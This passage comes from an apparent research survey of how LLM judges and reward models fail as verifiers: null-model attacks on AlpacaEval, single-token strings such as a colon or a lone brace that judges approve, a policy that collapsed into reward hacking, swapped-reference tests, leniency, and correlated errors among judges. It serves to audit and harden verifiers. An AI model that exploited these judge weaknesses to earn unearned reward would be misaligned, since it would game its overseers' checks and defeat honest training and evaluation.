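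In the best-known early audit of this kind, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction. They submitted them to AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard with 805 instructions on which a version of GPT-4 compares each response with one from a reference model. The main score is a win rate adjusted for length, since such judges tend to favor long responses. The best null model reached 86.5%, against 57.5% for the best verified entry at the time.

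That result is less relevant to prior-driven approval than it looks, because the winning text confused the judge about which parts of its input were instructions and which were responses. Zheng and colleagues also tried constants that merely praised themselves or asked for a good grade, and the same judge gave those win rates below 1%. The judge's weakness was serious, but it did not extend to all confident text.

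Simpler strings work on judges that grade against a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and training had in effect produced a null model. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge scored the outputs as about 90% correct.

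They then ran an audit with ten strings: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, and six phrases that might open a solution, including "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each string as an answer to 12 judges on five datasets of 933 to 6,000 questions each. The judges saw the question and the reference answer, and the prompt for the general-purpose judges told them to reject anything unclear or incomplete. Every approval was therefore a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false positive rate over all strings and datasets, its highest rate for any single combination of the two, and its agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance.

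| Judge | Average approval | Worst case | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge's agreement with people does not reliably predict these failures. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did but approved meaningless strings more than four times as often. An audit on ordinary answers will not find the problem, because ordinary answers rarely consist of only a colon. Letting the judge reason first did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues had judges think step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average rate of false approvals fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

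The last row of the table shows the judge they trained to fix the problem. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded examples, had another model write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, typically a statement of what the solution will do. They labeled these sentences incorrect, added them to the original examples, and trained the new judge on the combined set. None of the ten test strings was in the added data, so the near-zero rates show some generalization. But Multi-sub RM, which started from the same Qwen2.5-7B model and trained on only the original 160,000 examples, was already down to 1.1%. Most of the improvement over the untrained model seems to come from ordinary training as a grader, and the added examples removed most of the remaining errors.

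More recent judges still have such holes, though sometimes very few. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, submitted 14 fixed strings to seven judges on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, approved a lone opening brace on 84.7% of the problems, but no other string on more than 3.2%. An eighth judge, Qwen3.8-27B, approved nothing on more than 1.5%. (Lyu and colleagues combine such rates with how often a policy produces each string into an exposure score, which predicts the string that training will exploit first.)

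A low approval rate for one meaningless string is weak evidence about the next one. An auditor who had tried only "Thought process:" would have cleared Qwen3.6-35B. Lyu and colleagues found that even within a family of similar strings, one string's approval rate could differ from the family average by up to 67 percentage points. They also audited a judge that another group had made by further training a small model as a verifier. That training raised the model's accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the approval rate for the lone brace from 13% to 63%.

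### The constants that nobody seems to have tried

None of the strings in these audits is a plausible answer. No audit published in 2026 appears to have submitted a plausible constant, such as the most frequent number in a mathematics answer key, to a reward model or an LLM judge. The closest string in Lyu and colleagues' set is "True", which is an implausible answer to a mathematics problem. A visual question-answering system could score 87% by always answering "yes", a plausible constant, but an answer key graded the answers, so the score measured the dataset rather than a verifier. Claim-only tests, which hide the evidence from an automated fact-checker, are the closest equivalent.

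Success on meaningless strings may not carry over to well-formed wrong answers. The 20,000 examples that Zhao and colleagues added contain no final answer, so they teach a judge to reject responses without one, but not to reject well-formed answers that are right for other questions. The repaired judge may reject those too, since its other 160,000 examples include ordinary wrong answers, but its near-zero rates on meaningless strings don't show whether it does.

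When a verifier often approves meaningless strings, its approval rate for a plausible constant answer is also harder to interpret. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B approved a common number on 67% of the questions where that number was wrong. That is about its average approval rate for the ten meaningless strings, so the number's popularity might not explain the approvals. The result would be evidence that the model relies on the prior only if it approved the common number more often than both the meaningless string and the rarer plausible answer.

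The nearest evidence on plausible wrong answers comes from judges that have no reference answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compares two ways of using the same judge. The judge was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones when it only scored the answer it was given. When it first had to commit to its own answer, it approved only 1.2% of wrong answers in an audit of 128 problems. The judge could evidently spot the errors, but seeing a candidate answer before solving the problem made it worse at doing so. The wrong answers differed from question to question, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge approved common ones more often than rare ones.

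### Removing or swapping the question

When the question is removed, a good verifier that has a reference answer can often reach the same verdict as before by comparing two numbers. A verifier without a reference has only the question to judge an answer against, so removing the question should make its scores lose most of their usefulness.

*Veritas* (2026), an audit of the official graders of several benchmarks for AI agents, examined 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which relies on a single model judge. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of them (14%) when given the same input again. An auditor should therefore measure this rate before testing altered inputs, and count only the changes beyond it.

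The main study of missing questions, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tests reward models that score written solutions to mathematics problems without a reference. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the best one. The reward model then picked again with the question removed, and again with a question from another problem in its place. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions, in percent, on four datasets.

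| Reward model | Without selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 8B scoring outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B scoring steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The reward models still produced roughly 70% to 80% of their original improvement when the question was removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, and rely more on learned patterns of reasoning than on understanding the problem.

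A solution often restates its question. If it begins "The tank holds 40 liters and drains at 5 liters a minute", a reader can reconstruct the problem and check the arithmetic without seeing the original. Removing the question from the input then removes little information, so the small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of whether the reward model would have used the question. This is less of a problem for short answers, since "8" doesn't restate the question. But these reward models are meant to score written steps, and cutting a solution down to its final answer changed their scores more than any other cut did.

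Swapping the questions is a more informative test, and the results partly contradict the paper's title. A reward model that ignored the question would do just as well with the wrong one, but both Llama models lost their entire improvement. A perfect verifier would lose it too, since every solution would be wrong for the swapped question, leaving no basis for choosing among them. The Skywork model kept about half of its improvement, so it seems to rely on the solution's general appearance. But that half was only one percentage point, and a larger Skywork model kept almost none.

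Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the scores more than either of the other two changes to the question, especially on grade-school problems. They interpret this as sensitivity to numerical consistency. But a solution that uses 40 liters is wrong if the number in the question is now 70, so its score should fall. A verifier with prior-driven approval would have kept the score the same.

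*Poolwise* (2026) reports similar evidence for reward models that score general chat responses. It pairs a response with its original prompt and with four random ones, and records how often the original prompt gets the highest score. This happened 94% to 97% of the time with the real response, but only 19% to 21% of the time, which is chance among five prompts, when one fixed reply replaced it. The fixed reply rules out the possibility that the models simply scored some prompts higher whatever the response. The test is easy, though, because a model could pass it by matching topics. A recipe fits a question about cooking better than one about tax law, whether or not the recipe is any good.

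Removing the question can reduce false approvals by judges that have a reference answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's average approval of meaningless strings fell from 87.6% to zero when the question was removed. On MATH, a harder set, it fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. They suspect that a large judge that sees the question tends to solve it, compare its own solution with the reference, and approve because those two match, largely ignoring the submitted answer it was supposed to check. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and there a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

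If a verifier's verdict changes when the question is removed, the verifier may have been using the question well, or the question may have been misleading it. To tell which, an auditor has to check whether the changed verdicts became more or less accurate.

### Agents that do nothing

The simplest constant answer for an AI agent, which acts through tools such as a booking system, is to take no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, using the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

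Doing nothing can be the right outcome, unlike submitting a colon to a mathematics judge, so it is a plausible constant answer. If a customer asks for a forbidden change, the booking should stay as it is, and the empty agent leaves it that way. The grader's verdict on the booking is correct even though the agent never looked up the rules. Much of the 38% is therefore better described as lucky guessing than as false approval, and a more accurate check of the booking would not remove it. The problem does show up in the skill score, which for the GPT-4o agent is (0.35 − 0.38)/0.62, or about −0.05, with $C=0.38$.

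Benchmark designers can prevent this by making sure that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, whose items include choosing answers that are hard to guess and resisting agents that list every possible answer. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that satisfies 28 of the 33 checklist items that apply to it. Every reference solution uses at least three tools, and an attempt must pass every check that applies to it. A program inspects the final records, and language models judge the changes, the reply and whether the agent followed instructions.

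When a task always requires some action, doing nothing is not a plausible constant answer. A grader could approve it only by failing to read the outcome at all, as with the colon. A plausible default is a better test for these tasks. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to add bread rolls and croissants to a customer's order without knowing how many. It could have asked, but it entered one of each. The customer wanted 6 rolls and 24 croissants, and the program that checks the records rejected the attempt.

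When the agent needed information that only the user had, 248 of 18,000 attempts (1.4%) passed without the agent consulting the user. Yang and colleagues say that in these cases the agent had usually picked a default that happened to match or found a hint elsewhere in the records. The low rate suggests that common defaults rarely earn reward on this benchmark, which is close to what a plausible-constant probe would test.

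### Varying the answer instead of the question

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. Software engineers have long used this practice to test programs by feeding them large numbers of odd inputs. Ray starts from a few tasks and generates many distorted answers to each, whereas a constant-answer probe submits the same answer to many questions. A lenient and a stricter version of the verifier grade every answer, and the auditor inspects the ones that only the lenient version approves.

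Ray planted common programming mistakes in the lenient versions, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a response. These versions approved 83% of the incorrect mathematics answers, 87% of the incorrect tool calls and 56% of the incorrect programs, while the strict versions approved none. Since the mistakes were deliberate, these rates show that fuzzing can find such bugs, but not how common they are. Better evidence comes from math-verify, a widely used answer checker, which approved 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as incorrect. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether these are errors depends on how strictly one enforces the format.

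Another checker, jsonschema, approved none of 80 faulty tool calls, but Ray also recorded that it could parse none of them, so this apparently perfect result doesn't show that it can detect faults. Constant answers require the same caution, because a verifier that rejects a bare "8" only because it expects a full solution might still approve a full solution ending in a wrong 8.

Official graders also contain errors that nobody planted. *Veritas* tested the graders of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, with specially constructed answers and confirmed that 27 graders either approved a wrong answer or rejected a right one. One of them passed an analysis that used random numbers in place of the patients' survival times. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to an otherwise correct solution that was missing one piece of code.

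Near-misses like these test how closely a grader checks answers, but they are made by altering the correct answer to the same task. Ray's distorted answers also include missing markers, contradictions and loosely rounded numbers, but none was chosen because it is the usual answer to other tasks. A fuzzer could add the dataset's most frequent answer to its test cases with almost no extra work.

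## Experiments on whether judges follow the reference answer or their own memory

The audits with meaningless strings suggested that large judges may rely partly on their own solution even when they have a reference answer and only need to compare the submitted answer with it. Lee and colleagues tested this in the swapped-reference experiments mentioned earlier.

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and about 450 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They then replaced each reference answer in one of two ways. A random swap uses an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the same dataset. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, the original reference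 is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap is another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. They discarded swaps that agreed with the judges' own knowledge.

A language model then wrote a candidate response for each answer, which gives four pairings per question.

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
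| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |

The study's main measure is an accuracy gap, which is the judge's accuracy on the first two pairings minus its accuracy on the last two. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. One that grades purely from memory has a gap of 100 points, because it gets the first two right and the last two wrong. The judge should approve half of the pairings, so Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, and an accuracy of 50% gives a J of zero.

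The test covered thirteen judges, three from the GPT family, three from Llama and seven from Qwen. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, so its J dropped from 0.97 to about zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Some judges did worse than chance, including Qwen-2.5-72B, whose accuracy fell from 92.7% to 35.1%.

### Rejecting the reference or approving from memory

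A judge can lose accuracy by rejecting an answer that matches the reference or by approving one that matches only its own memory. The second error directly tests for prior-driven approval. The table shows the share of SciQ answers each judge approved when the reference was swapped for a random one.

| Judge | Matches the reference | Matches only memory | Youden's J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 0.91 |
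| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | about 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | −0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | −0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3% | 8.8% | 0.10 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 92.7% | 76.0% | 0.17 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% | −0.01 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 94.4% | 25.4% | 0.69 |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to match both the reference answer and its own memory. That makes it useless as a source of reward on these questions, but its errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B show the fault this report is about, because they approved the answer they remembered far more often than the reference answer.

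Some of those approvals could be plain leniency, since a judge that approves almost anything will also approve answers that match its memory. The plausible swaps can test this. "Buffon" and "Lehmann" are each wrong when the other is the reference, but only "Buffon" matches the judge's memory. In Lee and colleagues' breakdown by pairing, all thirteen judges approved the wrong answer on SciQ more often when it matched their memory. The difference ranged from 2.5 percentage points for GPT-5 (3.6% against 1.1%) to 28.6 for Qwen-2.5-72B (59.2% against 30.6%). This is good evidence that judges approve some answers because they match the judges' memory, and not only because of general leniency.

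On PopQA the difference nearly vanished, staying within about one point for twelve of the thirteen judges. Lee and colleagues suggest that "who" questions still make sense after a swap, which could hide the problem. Another possible reason is that the judges knew fewer of the answers. When they answered the questions themselves, they disagreed with the original reference on 15% to 44% of PopQA questions but only 2% to 11% of SciQ questions. (PopQA also makes it less likely that length explains the SciQ result. The instructions for writing candidates asked for longer text for original answers than for swapped ones, but they did so on every dataset.)

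A related experiment separates knowing a fact from recognizing a name. Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers with the names of either very popular or obscure people, as measured by Wikipedia page views. One swapped reference, for example, gave Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. Every judge had a larger accuracy gap with the popular names. Famous references were harder to accept, perhaps because a judge that knows a lot about Dwayne Johnson can tell that he wasn't in the film. If judges simply favored famous names, these references should have been easier to accept.

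### When the judge agrees with the swap

In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues selected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap almost disappeared on NQ-Open. They conclude that the judges can follow a swapped reference, and that the earlier failures come from a conflict with memory rather than trouble with the instructions or format.

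The control supports the second half of that conclusion less well than the first. On these questions, the *original* reference contradicts the judge's answer. If any contradiction made a judge ignore the reference, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference than with the swapped one, but the two were nearly the same. The judge may have been guessing when it gave its own answer, or may have recognized the right answer once it saw it. Some disagreements are also mild, such as "separationism" in the original reference and "secularism" in the judge's answer. The failures therefore seem to require the reference to contradict something the judge is confident about, and random swaps readily produce such contradictions.

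In the main experiment, the judges' memory is usually right and the reference is deliberately false. Overriding a false reference could even be useful, since real answer keys contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Developers should worry about the reverse case, which is harmful in training, where the answer key is correct and the judge remembers something false. The control comes closest to that case, and its result is fairly reassuring, though it doesn't isolate false beliefs that a judge holds with confidence.

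### Size, reasoning and instructions

Lee and colleagues claim that the problem persists as judges become more capable, and their results support this if capability means size. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy under the swapped reference fell from 57.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 45.7% for the 32B version and 35.1% for the 72B version. A larger model knows more, so it has more knowledge to set aside when the reference contradicts it.

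The claim does not hold for reasoning models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ with random swaps, but the version trained to think before answering lost only 13.8 on the same questions. Judges newer than GPT-5 may do at least as well, but the study includes none.

Thinking helped the smaller Qwen model much less, raising its accuracy under the swapped reference only from 54.7% to 58.3%. Its errors, however, changed from mostly wrong rejections to mostly wrong approvals. Without thinking, Qwen-3-4B rejected most answers of both kinds. With thinking, it approved 92.7% of the answers that matched the reference, but also 76.0% of those that matched only its memory. If used to provide a reward, the thinking version would often reward both answers, which favors the more common one. With plausible swaps, thinking reduced approvals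 from memory in both model sizes, from 29.5% to 22.3% for the 4B model and from 36.6% to 5.8% for the 30B model.

Asking an ordinary model to reason is less effective than training it to. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy gap on SciQ fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible swaps but rose from 48.7 to 66.2 with random ones. They read 50 cases in which this instruction had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge overrode the reference in its written reasoning. In one case, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the candidate matched the reference but that the answer should be Shere Khan, and rejected the candidate.

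Telling GPT-4o more bluntly to grade only by the reference and ignore outside knowledge reduced its gap with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Part of the original gap may therefore come from an unclear prompt, since the standard instructions don't cover references that look false. But most of the gap remained with the blunter instruction.

### Judges that approve too readily

The swapped references caused GPT-4o to reject too many answers, but on more ordinary material, LLM judges usually accept too many. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models commented on the mistakes, and the same models judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labeled the comments from six of the models and found about 92.5% of them valid.

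Most of the judges recognized over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones, which puts their J below 0.25. A judge at exactly those two thresholds would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, less than the 92.5% it would reach by approving every comment. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recognized 53.5% of the invalid comments and 83.8% of the valid ones, for a J of 0.37. By this measure it was more informative than the judges that approved nearly everything, although Jain and colleagues treat its low rate on valid comments as a serious weakness.

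Leniency of this kind is a prior in favor of the verdict "valid". At a base rate of 92.5%, the prior is about 3.6 bits. The judges didn't know the base rate, but they may have learned from other material that comments on code are usually sound. Favoring the verdict "valid" is different from favoring a common answer over a rarer one, which the study doesn't test for.

Jain and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, a minority veto, rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. It recognized 30.9% of invalid comments, against 19.2% for a majority vote, while still recognizing 95.5% of valid ones. The veto's estimate of the share of a model's comments that were valid was off by at most 2.8 points for any of the six models. A majority vote was off by up to 4.8 points, even after the researchers had repaired many of the missing verdicts.

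The estimate of the share of valid comments is much more accurate than the individual verdicts. If 92.5% of comments are valid, then of every 100 comments the veto wrongly rejects about 4 and wrongly approves about 5, and these errors nearly cancel. That is accurate enough for comparing models on a leaderboard, but a veto used as a reward would still approve 69% of the invalid comments.

The second correction estimates each judge's error rates and removes their effect. If $g$ is the true share of valid comments, the earlier formula for average reward gives the share that a judge approves as $P=\mathrm{FPR}+Jg$, so

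$$g=\frac{P-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

Jain and colleagues fit this relation to all 196 combinations of writer and judge at once, using the human labels to anchor the error rates. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for five of the writing models, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points, averaged over tests that each held out one model. Comparing this average with the veto's 2.8 points probably favors this method, because the 2.8 is the worst of six results.

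Dividing by $J$ makes the estimate sensitive to small changes in the approval rate. When $J$ is 0.21, a one-point change in that rate moves the estimate by nearly five points. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, an assumption that fails when a policy learns to exploit the judge's errors. And it corrects only an average, so a training algorithm that needs a reward for each answer can't use it directly.

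An earlier model by Thakur and colleagues describes leniency with two numbers. A judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$, and otherwise says "correct" with probability $P_+$. Its error rates follow:

$$\mathrm{TPR}=P_c+(1-P_c)P_+,\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=(1-P_c)P_+$$

$P_c$ equals Youden's J, the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones, and $P_+$ determines how the judge's errors divide between wrong approvals and wrong rejections. On trivia questions with reference answers, Thakur and colleagues estimated a $P_+$ of 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. Of the eight judges with reported estimates, only JudgeLM-7B fell below 0.5, at 0.19. With a $P_c$ of 0.66, Llama-2 70B would approve about 34% of wrong answers. A judge at the two thresholds from the programming study would have a $P_c$ of 0.21 and a $P_+$ of 0.95.

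In this model, the guess doesn't depend on the answer, so the errors are random in the sense used earlier. The model therefore can't represent a judge that is lenient only toward familiar answers. Thakur and colleagues' error analysis suggests that leniency is selective. GPT-4 caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" when the reference answer was "Edward VI".

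Judges aren't always lenient. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers lean toward accepting answers, but they also cite a mathematics reward model that approved only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were made by deliberately altering right ones, which may have made them easier to spot than a policy's natural mistakes.

### Judges that have to solve the question themselves

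A judge without a reference answer can rely only on its own ability. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 language models on nine sets of problems, both as solvers and as judges of other models' solutions. Models that solved more problems also tended to judge more accurately.

A judge's own ability limits it more on some tasks than on others. Someone who couldn't have solved a Sudoku can still easily check a completed one row by row, but checking who won a prize in 1974 takes the same knowledge as answering the question. Lu and colleagues measured a judge's benefit by how much more accurate the approved answers were than the solver's answers overall. Judges helped more on logic puzzles and mathematics than on tests of factual or specialist knowledge. A judge that lacks the relevant fact can only go by how plausible an answer sounds, so prior-driven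 approval is likely to be worst in such cases. Lu and colleagues didn't check whether the wrongly approved answers were the common ones.

Judges are worse at catching mistakes that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were in content across 132 pairings of different models, and found that the judge approved wrong answers more often when the solutions were more similar. Judging gave the smallest benefit when a model judged itself, and stronger solvers were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. This could partly reflect a preference for familiar text, but a shared misconception would have the same effect, because the judge would reach the same wrong answer.

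A judge can also fall behind as the policy improves during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that recognized 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. If a policy learns to solve a hard problem that its judge can't, the judge may well reject the solution and accept the policy's more convincing mistakes.

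### Why panels of judges add little

A natural remedy is to ask several judges and take a vote. This works well if they make different mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges is $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information:

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide only as much information as 1.04 independent votes, so asking the same judge repeatedly adds almost nothing.

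*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority judgment of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

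Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. All nine gave a wrong answer on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Better ways of combining the votes, even with access to the right answers, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated. People disagree about some of these items because they are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

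Shared errors can favor an uncommon answer. In about half of the cases where all of Kohli's judges were wrong, they had chosen "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of the items. The judges seem to share a way of reading sentences that makes them see contradictions too often. A policy could still exploit this bias, but a developer who knew only the base rates would not predict it.

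More capable judges may share even more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability grows, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), whose own results point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

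It is unclear why frontier judges' errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for weaker judges, and the correlation barely changed. Training three small models further with GRPO did not increase the correlation between their errors. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels are another possible cause. If a few labels are wrong, accurate judges will all be marked wrong on the same items, and because they make few other errors, those items would strongly affect the measured correlation.

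The mistakes of frontier judges and small open-weight judges were much less similar, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier judges had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate at 71.3%.

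## Evidence that judges and reward models prefer familiar text

Judges from different companies may share errors partly because they learned from much the same text, which makes the same phrasing familiar to all of them. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. Perplexity averages the probabilities that a language model gives to the $n$ tokens of a text $y$, each based on the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

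$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. The more a model expects a text, the lower the perplexity. The same text can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another.

In a long text, perplexity mostly reflects style. Suppose a 200-token solution ends in a wrong number to which the model assigns one-twentieth the probability of the right one. This adds only $\ln 20/200\approx0.015$ to the average negative log-probability per token, so perplexity rises by about 1.5%. Vocabulary and sentence structure affect nearly every token and can easily change perplexity by more. A link between perplexity and a judge's scores is therefore weak evidence that the judge favors common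 final answers, unless the texts are very short.

### Early studies of familiarity

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of human experts. They grouped the summaries by rating and used an older OpenAI model to calculate each group's average perplexity. They also did this for the original articles. The table shows their results for coherence, one of four qualities that GPT-4 and the experts rated.

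| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, rated by GPT-4 | Articles, rated by experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The experts' ratings show a slight trend toward familiar summaries, which may have been a little better. GPT-4's ratings show a much steeper trend. Unlike the experts, GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of familiar *articles*. Part of the contrast could come from how each used the scale, since the summaries a rater gives a 5 will be a more extreme group if the rater seldom gives 5s.

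In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two models, and had eight of the models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

This gap looks like self-preference, but some of it could come from how often people preferred GPT-4's responses, which was in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (88%). When a model usually wins, its few losses are likely to include many close calls, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with people more often on those.

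Wataoka and colleagues could also calculate perplexities for six of the judges. Four of these favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, the same four chose a response about equally often whether or not they had written it. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference but was not among the six, because the researchers had no access to its probabilities. They also compared the judges' choices with human preferences, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity made a judge accept wrong answers.

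### When the judge's own answer is better

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that answered more questions correctly also judged more accurately, and they preferred their own answers more often. That preference was mostly justified. In MATH-500 comparisons where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own answer.

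The harm is concentrated in the questions the judge itself gets wrong. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH-500, and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. If preferring its own answer counts as approval, its false-positive rate on MATH-500 is 0.86 and its Youden's J is at most 0.14. The 96.6% is high mainly because Qwen was seldom wrong when the other model was right.

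This design measures correctness but doesn't show why the judge picks the wrong answer. A judge that couldn't solve the problem might also have accepted a wrong answer from any other model.

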